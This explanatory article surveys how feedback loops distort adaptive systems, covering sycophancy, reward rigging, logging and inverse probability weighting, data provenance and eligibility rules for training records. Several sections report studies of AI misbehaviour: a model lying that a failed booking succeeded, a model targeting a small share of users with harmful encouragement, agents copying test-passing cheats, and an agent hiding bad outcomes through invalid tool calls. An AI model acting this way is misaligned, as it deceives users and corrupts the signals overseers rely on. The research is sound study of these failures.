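Raters may not be biased towards agreement in general. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded answers in three large sets of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and often in cases where the user was right. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points towards agreement in votes from Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing models, but 2.3 points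 against it in a dataset designed to collect diverse values. A developer's choice of raters and instructions can therefore determine whether the ratings contain a bias to amplify.

Some sycophancy also arises without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

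### Targeting some users or lowering the bar for all

Users also can't complain about a fault they can't see. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small and now old model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip for a user, but the booking tool returned an error the user couldn't see. Reporting the error tended to earn bad ratings, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

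In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist about harmful desires, such as to use drugs or steal. Even when only 2% of users rated encouragement highly, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it gave the other 98% appropriate advice. This would barely change an average over all users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also showed no difference from the original model in the 2% case.

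Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to 75% of the total, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harm. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for instance by bringing up the weather at the destination.

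Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when a model, unlike the therapy model, can't tell its users apart. They trained a small model to offer emotional support and used the simulated user's emotional reaction as the reward. Some users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the researchers varied their share from 0% to 50%. They tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts, and Reddit's readers had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

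The original model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure at 34–36%, and each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of such users raised it by 3–4 points. Explicitly asking for honesty made almost no difference, as endorsement rose by 11 points for posters who asked and by 13 points for those who didn't. The model could still distinguish between posters who were at fault and those who weren't, but it endorsed both groups more often.

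When Zhang and colleagues stated each user's goal during training, the model endorsed at least 96% of the users seeking validation, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than before. Hiding users' characteristics from a model may therefore prevent it from targeting particular users but make its answers less candid for everyone.

Both experiments used simulated users, so neither measures how often real users reward such behaviour. But they show that harm can develop even when no outsider deliberately submits false feedback.

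### Accepted cheats spread between agents

A score can also change behaviour without any training if other agents see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most running on gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent worked on a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions told agents to report a task they could not complete and not to write code tailored to the tests.

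Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code in a shared record, where an automatic check marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The acceptance rule had an effect even before anyone had cheated. Among agents who had not seen a teammate's work, those whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for those whose instructions left that sentence out.

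Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat shows other agents both that cheating is allowed and how to do it. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But rejecting a cheat still leaves its code visible. When an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat.

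In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no acceptance labels, the share of cheats rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

The evidence is mixed on whether an accepted cheat has lasting effects. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent received only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem. All the models had fixed parameters, and Vaid leaves open whether an accepted cheat would do lasting damage once it entered a training set or a shared memory.

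### Rewards that a policy cannot rig

A policy can influence its score more directly if it also affects the scoring rule. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximize reward. In its example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and treats the answer as final. Rewards are easier to get as a banker (10) than as a doctor (1).

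A history h is the full sequence of the agent's actions and observations, and a learning process assigns each history a probability P(R | h) for every possible reward function. The process is unriggable if the expected reward function,

Σ P(h | π) · E[R | h], summed over all histories h,

is the same for every policy π, whatever has happened so far. The agent then can't push the learning in a preferred direction on average. The process is uninfluenceable if

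P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h), summed over all possible environments μ.

Under this stronger condition, facts about the environment determine the reward function, and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. The child's case depends on what the parents would answer.

| What the child knows about the parents | Learning process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | uninfluenceable | none, since either answer reveals the same fact |
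| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | unriggable but influenceable | none on average, but it decides the career if they disagree |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | riggable | it decides the career |

An agent that can rig the process that sets its reward function may accept a sure loss. Suppose a child asks one parent which career to pursue, and the answer determines which career is rewarded. Asking the mother leads to a career worth 10 points, while asking the father leads to becoming a doctor, worth 1 point. Asking the mother also loses the child 1 point, whatever the career. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than 1. If the reward function were already fixed, asking the father would be better whichever career it rewarded, because the child would avoid the 1-point loss.

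The agent may also avoid learning. Armstrong and colleagues simulated a case in which both parents would say "doctor" if asked, but the learning process weighted each career at one half until the agent asked one of them. The agent therefore collected the banker's money without asking either parent. Its recorded score was 4.9, although its score by the correct reward function was −0.1. Composer's invalid tool calls similarly kept an unfavourable score out of the data.

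A policy can exploit its scoring process even when that process is unriggable. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a chess program plays white or black, and the program is rewarded if its side wins. Suppose it can also swap the rewards before the toss, so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Rewards for a white win and a black win remain equally likely, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing is easier than winning.

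Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. They give the agent the reward it would have learned under some fixed default policy, for example if nobody had switched it on, so its real actions can't change that reward. For a chatbot, however, this would mean using the ratings people would have given without the chatbot's influence, which nobody observes.

The condition also makes oversight harder. A learning process that people can modify while the agent runs is almost certainly riggable, so they have to settle a great deal in advance to meet the condition. An uninfluenceable reward can still be wrong. Composer, for example, exploited gaps in its scoring rule without changing the rule.

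### Incentives that the training method hides

Developers might instead train a policy only on immediate rewards, so that it gains nothing from changing its users or its future data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this protection can fail. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the training method can lead the policy to learn the behaviour, and pursued if the policy does it.

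Krueger and colleagues used a game that an agent plays against its own past choices. Defecting gains the agent half a point now but loses it a full point in the next round, so cooperating scores higher only over time. An agent trained on immediate reward should defect, and simple learners did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many agents in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. The agents often learned to cooperate, even though each still trained on immediate reward, because the outer loop selected those that had benefited from their own earlier choices.

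In a simulated news service, the same outer loop made predictions of users' clicks more accurate, but it also made users' interests and the mix of users change faster. Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through different copies of the environment, so that the later benefits of one learner's actions went to another. This worked in the simple tests, with some exceptions, but not in the news simulation.

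A company creates a similar outer loop when it trains on immediate feedback and then keeps whichever version retains the most users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should penalise flattery that people come to regret, but it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies them. Williams and colleagues trained models on conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, however, and expect manipulation to become more effective as the methods improve.

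## What must be recorded about each decision and its outcome?

Correcting for a feedback loop takes more data than most systems keep. A lender that stores only applications and repayments can't tell how its own choices shaped them. It also needs to record what information the scorecard had when it made each decision, how likely each applicant was to get a loan, and whether each "repaid" entry came from a payment or from a guess. Agarwal and colleagues built the first two requirements into the Decision Service, the Microsoft system that chose articles for MSN.

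### Explore, log, learn, deploy

The Decision Service divides the feedback loop among four components. The explore component receives the context x and a unique key for the event, then chooses an action a partly at random. It immediately sends the log component the key, x, a and the probability p with which it chose a. If the reader clicks, the website reports the click under the same key, and the log component joins it to the decision. The learn component trains models on the joined records and gives each one an identifier. The deploy component stores the models and supplies the latest one to the explore component.

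On MSN, the service picked an article at random for a third of its decisions. It waited ten minutes for a click, recorded a 0 if none came, and updated the live model every five minutes. In a two-week test on one part of the homepage, readers clicked over 25% more often than with the editors' ordering.

The service also records which model made each decision and derives its random numbers from the event's key, so engineers can rerun a decision and get the same action. They found several faults, including one case of lost data, by looking for the point where a rerun began to differ from the original.

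### Estimating a policy that nobody has run

The action probability allows an analyst to use one policy's log to evaluate another policy. Suppose the analyst wants to know what would have happened if the policy had always chosen action B. In a given case, let y be the outcome that B would produce. The policy chose B with probability p, and otherwise y remains unknown. The analyst scores the case as y/p if the policy chose B and as 0 if it didn't. Averaged over the policy's random choice, the score is

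p · (y/p) + (1 − p) · 0 = y.

The score for a single case is usually far off, but the errors cancel out on average. For any policy π and N logged decisions, the estimate is therefore

V(π) = (1/N) · Σ yᵢ/pᵢ, summed over the decisions where π would have chosen the logged action.

This method is called inverse probability weighting. The filter for police data uses the same principle but discards records instead of weighting them.

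Here is the calculation for 1,000 decisions between two actions.

| | Action A | Action B |
|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 900 | 100 |
| Successes | 270 | 40 |
| True action probability | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Estimated value of always choosing it | (270/0.9)/1,000 = 0.3 | (40/0.1)/1,000 = 0.4 |
| Estimate if the log gives B's probability as 0.2 | 0.3 | (40/0.2)/1,000 = 0.2 |

B looks better with the correct probabilities, but with the wrong probability for B, each of its successes counts for 5 instead of 10, and the analyst would choose A. The analyst can catch an error this large by adding up the weights 1/p of the decisions that took B, which should come to roughly the total number of decisions. The sum is 1,000 with the correct probability but only 500 with the wrong one.

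In this example, the plain success rates of 30% and 40% match the weighted estimates because the probabilities are the same in every case. Weighting matters when the probabilities depend on the context. Suppose a site has 500 keen readers, 50% of whom would click on B if shown it, and 500 casual readers, 10% of whom would click. The policy shows B to keen readers with probability 0.8 and to casual readers with probability 0.2. B gets 200 clicks from the 400 keen readers who see it and 10 from the 100 casual readers who do, a success rate of 42%. The weighted estimate is (200/0.8 + 10/0.2)/1,000, or 30%, which is the rate the site would get if it showed B to everyone.

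One log can be used to evaluate a great many policies, because the error bound grows only with the logarithm of their number. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that comparing a billion policies requires about as much data as 21 ordinary A/B tests. For the media site Complex, they used logged data to find a better exploration method and learning rate without new live experiments.

Each record needs a timestamp as well as a probability, because the estimates apply only to the period that the log covers. A policy trained on one day of MSN data got 73% as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that day's data, and 46% as many the day after.

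### Small probabilities and untried actions

If an action has the same probability p in every case and succeeds at a rate v, the standard error of its estimate is

√((v/p − v²)/N).

In the example with 1,000 decisions, the standard error is about 0.016 for A and 0.06 for B, so B's lead of 0.1 could be due to chance. If the policy had chosen B with probability 0.01, B's standard error would be 0.2. The log would contain about ten decisions for B, and one more success would raise B's estimate by 0.1.

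The problem gets worse when one decision affects the next. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that offer help without being asked, gives the formula for sequences, which multiplies the weights of all the steps so far. Suppose the logged agent chose between two options at random ten times in a row, and an analyst wants to evaluate a policy that always takes the first option. Only one run in 1,024 will match the new policy at every step, and that run gets a weight of 1,024. Long generated texts have the same problem, because the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its words.

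If the policy never chooses an action, as with loans to applicants below a strict cut-off, its probability p is 0 and the log contains no cases from which to estimate that action's value.

Randomisation and logged probabilities are unnecessary when the outcome of one action also reveals the outcomes of the others. Microsoft's cloud service used to wait ten minutes for an unresponsive virtual machine to recover. Its logs recorded when each machine recovered, so Agarwal and colleagues could calculate the result of any shorter wait, and they estimated that a better policy would save 19% of the wasted time. But once the service stops waiting earlier, its logs no longer record whether a machine would have recovered if given longer, so it needs randomisation and logged probabilities.

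### How logs go wrong

Agarwal and colleagues measured the damage from five faults that they had either met in practice or regarded as known risks. They divided a day of MSN data into training and test parts, introduced one fault into the training part, and trained a policy on it. They then compared the policy's estimated performance on the training and test data. With correct data, the two estimates were within 5% of each other.

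| Fault | How the researchers simulated it | Ratio between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's choice appears among the features | they added a feature that marked the chosen article | 8.7 |
| The action probability is wrong | they overrode 10% of the actions, as an editor might | 3.0 |
| A feature is available at only one of the two stages | they removed readers' demographic data | 2.4 |
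| Some outcomes arrive sooner than others | they moved clicks on the top two articles ahead of the rest | 1.3 |
| A feature changes after the decision | they reset the browsing history in 20% of records | 1.2 |

The formula for inverse probability weighting may explain why the first fault is so damaging. A model whose inputs reveal the logged action can learn to pick that action every time. Its choices then match every record, so every record's weighted outcome counts toward its estimated value. In the example with actions A and B, that estimate would be 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, although neither action succeeds more than 40% of the time.

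The ratios come from a single day on one website, and the order could be different elsewhere. Changed features did little harm on MSN but could ruin a credit scorecard. If a lender looks up applicants' credit scores when it trains the model, instead of storing the scores it used for the decisions, the scores of people who defaulted will already have fallen. The model will learn to predict defaults from a consequence of default, and it will do well in tests but poorly on new applicants. The log therefore has to contain the value itself, not just a reference to a database entry that another program may update.

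A system can also attach outcomes to the wrong decisions, for instance by matching clicks to articles by time instead of by key. Suppose that in the example, half of the outcomes are attached to random decisions. The overall success rate is 31%, so B's estimate falls from 0.4 to about 0.355 and A's rises from 0.3 to about 0.305. This halves the estimated difference between the actions, but no total in the log looks wrong.

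The log needs a code for missing outcomes that is separate from the code for failure. The Decision Service records a 0 when no click arrives in time, which makes sense for news. A lender that recorded a 0 for every loan not repaid within a month would count nearly all its good customers as failures. Separate codes let an analyst choose a different waiting period later.

### Where an outcome came from

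The recorded outcome of a decision can be misleading even if the decision itself was logged perfectly. For example, y = 1 could mean that money arrived in an account, that a customer ticked a box, or that a model predicted that repayment was likely.

| Origin of the outcome | Lender | Coding agent | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | the payment arrives | the change passes its tests | the measurement may miss what matters |
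| Reported by a person | a borrower gives a reason for paying late | a developer rates the answer | people forget, misjudge or have motives of their own |
| Inferred by another model | a credit agency's model estimates that a refused applicant would have repaid | a second model judges the code | the model may repeat the same error in every similar case |
| Produced by the policy itself | the scorecard labels a refused applicant "good" | the agent notes that it solved the task | it adds no independent evidence |

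Tang and colleagues recommend recording whether a label came from a real user, an expert, a simulator or a language model. They also want evaluations to distinguish whether users accept, ignore, reject, correct or undo an agent's help. Storing these responses as 1 or 0 requires deciding which ones count as positive, and nobody can recover the original responses from those values later.

The name of a field can also add an interpretation to the recorded data. ProAgentBench, a test for agents that offer help on a computer, uses a month of activity logs and treats the moments when people opened a language model as the moments when they needed help. Their need is inferred from the logged action, so people who needed help but didn't ask for it count as not needing any.

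A policy may partly cause even a measured outcome, as when a high interest rate leads to a default. The record must therefore include the outcome's origin along with the action, its probability and the policy version, so that an analyst can look for such effects.

### The lineage of one label

A single field for the origin is enough for a payment. It isn't enough for a label that several programs produced in sequence. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, provides a general vocabulary for such histories. It has three basic types:

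- An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a label or a version of a model.
- An activity happens over a period of time and uses or generates entities, as a training run does.
- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity. It can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software.

Suppose a lender's training data contain the label "good" for applicant 4127, whom the lender refused. In PROV's terms, the label might have this lineage:

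```
label "good" for applicant 4127
  was generated by: labelling run, 3 March
      used: application 4127, as it stood at the decision
      used: scorecard version 7
          was generated by: training run, 10 January
              used: repayment records of accepted applicants
      was associated with: labelling program
          acted on behalf of: the lender's risk team
```

The links run from later things to earlier ones, so a reader can start with a suspicious item and work backwards. W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013) gives the example of a blogger who suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime figures. She traces the chart to the person and company that made it, and then to the government dataset behind it. Tracing applicant 4127's label the same way leads to a scorecard and other people's repayments, but not to any payment by applicant 4127.

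If someone corrects the label, PROV represents the corrected label as a new entity that is a revision of the old one. A training run that used the old label stays linked to it, so an analyst can still find out what the model was trained on. The standard also allows a set of provenance statements to have its own provenance, which is useful if the lender wants to know who supplied the statements.

PROV records links but doesn't define how doubt about one item affects the items derived from it. The simplest rule is to treat anything derived from a doubtful item as doubtful until somebody checks it against independent evidence. Suppose a lender has labels for 1,000 people. It observed whether 800 of them repaid, and 40 defaulted. Its scorecard labelled the other 200 "good". A report based on all the labels would give a default rate of 4%, which would look like a measurement to a user who received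 only that figure. If the report also states where the labels came from, the user can see that the observed rate was 5% and that the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 4% to 24%.

Marking data as "doubtful" is too crude for an adaptive policy, because after the first few updates almost all of the lender's data depends in some way on an earlier scorecard and would carry the mark. Recording the share of inferred labels, or a range like the one above, preserves more information. It also matters whether an input had any effect. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never puts it on the canvas, so the painting doesn't derive from that paint. Similarly, a log may record that a training run used a million records without recording which of them changed the model.

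### A right answer from the wrong authority

Agents that consult documents add another requirement, because a correct outcome doesn't prove that the agent had a valid reason for its decision. Salas (2026), in *Correct Is Not Governed*, tested this with five invented office decisions and 13 documents. Some documents were current policies, while others were drafts, expired waivers or exceptions for other situations. A small language model, Phi-4, searched the documents, chose an action and cited documents to justify it. Salas ran every case three times.

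The model chose the right action in all 15 runs, but in six of them it cited documents that had no authority over the case. All six runs came from two cases in which no policy applied. For a harmless change to an internal tool's appearance, the model cited an irrelevant exception and an irrelevant branding standard. For a proposal to use biometric data, it cited a research note. Its instructions were to reject material of this kind, and the documents' status was visible to it.

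Salas compared this with a system in which a separate model call first judges which documents apply, and ordinary software then stores that judgement and ties the decision to it. One version took these steps only when the model signalled that a case needed them. It made no citation errors and used 20% more model calls. Another version took them for every case and cited an irrelevant exception in two runs. Salas notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of storing the judgement from the effect of the additional call.

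An agent that stores its successful cases in memory could use the research note as a precedent for the next biometric proposal, and the outcome field would read "correct" both times.

Salas also examined claims that work was finished. Agents had to complete six tasks to set up a new supplier, and one task lacked the required evidence. The agents that checked their own plans still declared the job complete in all three runs. The system that demanded evidence for each task kept the job open.

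Lineage also saved work when a rule changed. A new privacy policy affected one of the six tasks. A system without lineage repeated all six in each of three runs, for a total of 18. A system that had recorded which tasks depended on the old policy repeated only three across the three runs. Both systems ended up in the correct state.

These tests are small, and Salas wrote the cases himself. One of his own results is another reason for caution. His rule for detecting incomplete files of documents worked perfectly on his own examples. On 30 files that other AI agents had assembled and reviewed, it caught all 23 incomplete files but also blocked all seven complete ones. The software applied the rule exactly as written, but the rule was wrong. Similarly, if a model decides that the wrong policy applies, the system will preserve that decision unchanged.

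### Standards and official guidance

Governments now recommend much of this record-keeping, though mainly to protect against attackers. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the NSA wrote with other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to trace where their data came from and log their path through an AI system. It recommends that whoever changes a dataset sign the change digitally, and that a permanently altered item become a new entry with a description of what changed, much like a revision in PROV. It also advises organisations to check that the descriptions of their data are complete before training on them.

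The guide's most relevant advice for adaptive policies is that new data and user feedback need the same security as the original training data, and that each addition calls for fresh testing. Many organisations protect their training files carefully but treat clicks and ratings as ordinary website traffic, even though these are the training data in a system that retrains every few hours.

In March 2026, New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre and agencies from seven other countries released *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*. It states that methods for showing every change to a dataset since its creation are still under development. It also advises organisations to prefer real data to generated data, or to give real data more weight. They can do this only if their records distinguish between the two.

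A common format would help such information survive when data move between companies. The standards body OASIS is working on one that covers the origin, movement, integrity and quality of data. It builds on a specification by the Data & Trust Alliance. The Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* describes that specification as the first to span several industries. The OASIS draft is dated 7 May 2026 and was open for public comment until 12 June, according to *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (OASIS, 2026).

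A good description of a dataset can't replace a log of individual decisions. A lender could fully document the source, owner and quality of its loan data and still have no record of its action probabilities. PROV lets users add their own attributes, so the lender could use it to attach the probability and policy version to each decision, but only if it saved them when it made the decision.

### What provenance can't establish

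Provenance describes where data came from, but the data can still be false. For example, a police force could trace every report in its database to a caller and still undercount crime in districts where people rarely call. The NSA makes a similar point about content credentials, signed descriptions attached to images and other media. They help a viewer judge whether a picture is authentic but can't establish that what it shows is true.

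Records of origin can be false. A digital signature or a hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) can show that a file has changed since it was published, but NCSC-NZ warns that neither reveals earlier changes. If a lender signs a file that records model-generated labels as actual payments, the signature will still be valid. Tamper-evident storage has the same limit, because it protects false records as well as true ones.

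Large public image datasets often consist of links to pictures on other websites, not the pictures themselves. When a site's domain registration lapses, anyone can buy the domain and replace the pictures without changing the list of links. The NSA puts the cost of gaining enough control to corrupt such a dataset at about $1,000 in many instances and at $60 in one. If the curator stored a hash of each picture when adding it to the list, later users would be able to detect a replacement.

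Detailed logs also put people's privacy at risk. A lender that follows the Decision Service's example would keep a copy of everything it knew about each applicant when it made the decision. NCSC-NZ notes that large collections of personal data attract attackers. Tang and colleagues want agents to collect and keep only what a declared purpose requires, and to let users see and delete their data. That conflicts with an append-only log. NSA recommends such logs where feasible but accepts that organisations may need to delete old material.

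If the lender saves the probability of each action, it can delete some of the data behind the decision. Inverse probability weighting requires the probability that the old policy actually used, but not every feature that went into it. The lender could delete an applicant's browsing history and still evaluate any new scorecard that doesn't use it. But it could no longer rerun the original decision or test a scorecard that does use browsing history.

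Deleting whole records is harder to correct for. If people who defaulted ask for deletion more often than people who repaid, the remaining log will make every policy that approved them look better than it was. An anonymous count of deleted records would at least show an analyst that outcomes are missing, though not what they were.

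## Which records should be allowed to drive an update?

A lender with a complete log still has to decide which records its next scorecard may learn from. The failures described so far suggest seven eligibility criteria, which the lender has to fix before it sees the results:

- The outcome has had time to appear. A borrower who has missed no payments after two weeks has shown very little, because most defaults come later.
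- The lender knows the chance of observing the outcome, and that chance is above zero. It can then weight the record to represent similar cases whose outcomes it didn't see.
- The evidence does not depend on the state being updated. A label written by the scorecard can only teach the next scorecard what the current one already predicts. Balachandran's frozen reference met this condition.
- Exclusion does not depend on a result the policy can control. Cursor broke this rule by discarding invalid tool calls, which Composer then learned to make on hard tasks.
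- The source has the authority to supply this kind of evidence. A bank can confirm that a payment arrived, but a salesperson's note can't.
- The lesson applies beyond the case it came from. One borrower who missed payments while in hospital and later caught up doesn't show that late payers are safe.
- The lender has not reserved the record for evaluation. A scorecard will do well on cases it trained on, whether or not it has improved.

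Based on these criteria, the lender can use a record as it stands, weight it, hold it until missing evidence arrives, or exclude it from the update. *TRACE* (2026) describes a gate for agents' memories with similar outcomes: commit, commit with a qualifier, quarantine, or reject. Each quarantined record lists the evidence it lacks, and the gate re-evaluates the record when that evidence arrives.

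### Six loan records

Suppose the lender approves everyone above its cut-off and a random one in twenty applicants below it. It judges each loan after twelve months.

| Record | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loan above the cut-off, 14 months old, all payments received | use | the outcome is final, and every such applicant gets a loan |
| Randomly approved loan below the cut-off, 13 months old, repaid | weight by 20 | it represents 20 similar applicants, of whom the lender refused 19 |
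| Loan two weeks old, no missed payments | hold | a default could still come |
| Refused application | exclude | no repayment outcome will ever appear |
| Refused applicant whom the scorecard labelled "good" | exclude | the label comes from the model being updated |
| Default that the borrower disputes | hold | someone independent of the scorecard must check the payments |

The weight of 20 changes if the lender reserves some of these loans for testing. If a coin toss at approval sends half of the randomly approved loans to the test set, an applicant below the cut-off reaches the training data with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the loans left for training need a weight of 1/0.025 = 40. The toss has to happen at approval because a lender that chose the test loans later could move awkward results out of the training data.

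Some systems fill in a missing outcome with the model's own prediction. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) uses this shortcut as a baseline, describes the filled-in value as a biased proxy, and prefers inverse probability weighting.

### Why excluded records still count

A record that can't train the scorecard still belongs in the lender's totals. As with refused applicants, the lender can find the range that must contain the true default rate by counting the missing outcomes first as all good and then as all bad.

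The range matters most in comparisons between policies. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) evaluates mandatory payment schedules for pawn loans. Some loans were unfinished when the observation period ended, so the paper recalculates the effect with all of those loans repaid, with all of them in default, and with one group's repaid and the other's in default.

A lender can also check whether loans on hold could reverse a comparison between two scorecards. Suppose each scorecard approved 1,000 loans and has 50 on hold, and the new one has 80 defaults against 100 for the old. If all the new scorecard's held loans default and all the old one's are repaid, the new scorecard ends up worse, with 130 defaults against 100.

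Counting excluded records can also reveal when a policy affects which of its own records are eligible for updates. For example, when Composer learned to make invalid tool calls, a count of discarded records would have risen.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Suppose 12% of a lender's borrowers default within a year, in equal numbers each month. The lender has four batches of 1,000 loans, aged 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, with 30, 60, 90 and 120 defaults so far. Its estimate of the yearly default rate depends on how it treats the loans that are less than a year old.

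| Treatment of unfinished loans | Calculation | Estimated default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count "no default yet" as repaid | 300/4,000 | 7.5% |
| Drop loans without a final outcome | 300/(300 + 880) | 25.4% |
| Use only the batch that is a year old | 120/1,000 | 12% |

Counting "no default yet" as success distorts the newest data most. The three-month-old loans appear to have a default rate of 3%, a quarter of the true figure. If the lender has just started lending to a new kind of customer, those customers will look much safer than equally risky customers with older loans, and the lender will approve more of them under the next scorecard.

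Dropping unfinished loans causes the opposite error, because a default is known as soon as it happens, while a good loan can be confirmed only at the end of the year. *Approaches for modelling the term-structure of default risk under IFRS 9* (2025), a tutorial for lenders, cites a comparison in which estimates that ignored unfinished cases consistently understated survival, and the error grew with the share of unfinished cases.

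Waiting for every outcome gives the right answer here but leaves recent data unused. *Gradient Boosting Survival Tree with Applications in Credit Scoring* (2019) left out LendingClub loans issued after 2013 because they had less than 24 months of observations. It used 224,407 of the dataset's 855,527 loans for training and testing.

The standard correction comes from survival analysis. It divides the year into windows and estimates the risk of default in each window separately, so a three-month-old loan can already contribute to the estimate for the first quarter. Tejera Vicente, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *MTL-MHOL*, apply the method to online advertising, where purchases can follow long after a click. Record i counts towards window b with the weight

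ω = m · r,

where m is 1 if the window has fully elapsed and r is 1 if the event had not already happened in an earlier window. Otherwise they are 0. If h₁, h₂ and so on are the estimated risks in the successive windows, the overall probability of the event is

1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_B).

The lender's four batches give these figures:

| Quarter of the loan's life | Eligible loans | Defaults | Risk in that quarter |
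|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4,000 | 120 | 3.00% |
| Second | 2,910 | 90 | 3.09% |
| Third | 1,880 | 60 | 3.19% |
| Fourth | 910 | 30 | 3.30% |

The four survival rates multiply to 0.88, so the estimated default rate is 12%, and every batch has contributed to it. The estimate for the fourth quarter still comes entirely from the oldest loans. If the lender has since relaxed its standards, that estimate will be too low for newer loans.

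Tejera Vicente and colleagues treat a window as complete once a purchase has happened, since the outcome is then known. A lender who applied the same rule to defaults would overestimate risk, because the outcome would determine which records enter early. A four-month-old loan that defaulted last week would count towards the second quarter, while four-month-old loans in good standing would not. It is safer to wait until the window has closed before counting either kind of loan.

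In their tests, the method matched an advanced reweighting method and clearly beat simpler models trained only on fully matured outcomes. Those simpler models were also less flexible, so the gain over them doesn't come only from how the method handles delay.

Advertisers can also avoid waiting. *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019) tested a method on Twitter data that labels every displayed advert a failure at once and enters it again as a success if the user responds. If the true response rate is p, successes make up p/(1 + p) of the resulting records. Weights of 1 + p for successes and (1 − p)(1 + p) for failures restore the correct proportions. On a measure where higher is better, the method scored 11.47, compared with 8.02 for waiting one hour and 11.21 for waiting nine. But p isn't known in advance. The method uses the model's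 current estimate instead, as *Real Negatives Matter* (2021) points out, so the weights depend on the model being updated.

### When some feedback never arrives

Some outcomes never reach the system. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) weights each late outcome by the inverse of its chance of arriving, because outcomes beyond a maximum delay are lost. A single weight for all outcomes would be wrong for a lender whose defaults are more likely to reach the log than its repayments.

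Chen and Cheng (2026), in *Situated Memory for Future Agent Decisions*, studied delayed and incomplete feedback in an agent's memory. They simulated an agent that handles refunds and has room for only one note, about eligibility for either online or in-store refunds. The agent starts with an estimate R₀ of the loss from keeping a given note and corrects it with the n losses Lᵢ that have arrived by the cut-off:

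new estimate = R₀ + Σ(Lᵢ − R₀)/(n + λ).

The constant λ, which was 12 in the experiment, stops a few early results from moving the estimate far. If R₀ is 5 and three losses of 2 arrive, the estimate falls only to 4.4. After 48 such losses it falls to 2.6.

When outdated starting estimates made the agent prefer the wrong note, feedback reduced its losses by 38.5%, even though only about half the outcomes arrived and those came late. Its total loss with feedback was 33,082, close to the 32,793 of an agent that knew the true values. The benefit was almost the same when only a quarter of outcomes arrived. But when the starting estimates were correct, feedback slightly increased the losses, because a noisy update can overturn a good choice.

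Missing outcomes did little harm here because the simulation removed them at random. In a second simulation, the agent chose whether to release, hold or retest batches of goods, and the log showed whether a batch was good only if the agent had retested it. As a result, the log had no outcomes for 12 of the 18 combinations of situation and stored note. In one context, the log was equally compatible with a 10% and a 90% chance that a batch was good. Holding was better at 10% and releasing at 90%, and more records of retested batches could not show which chance was correct.

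Chen and Cheng then verified a random sample of the other decisions. The 1,494 extra labels cut operating losses by 1,211 units but cost 1,793 units to collect. Verification would have broken even at 0.81 units per check, but each check cost 1.2. If the records don't show which policy is better, Chen and Cheng's procedures keep the current policy or collect more evidence.

### True records that teach false lessons

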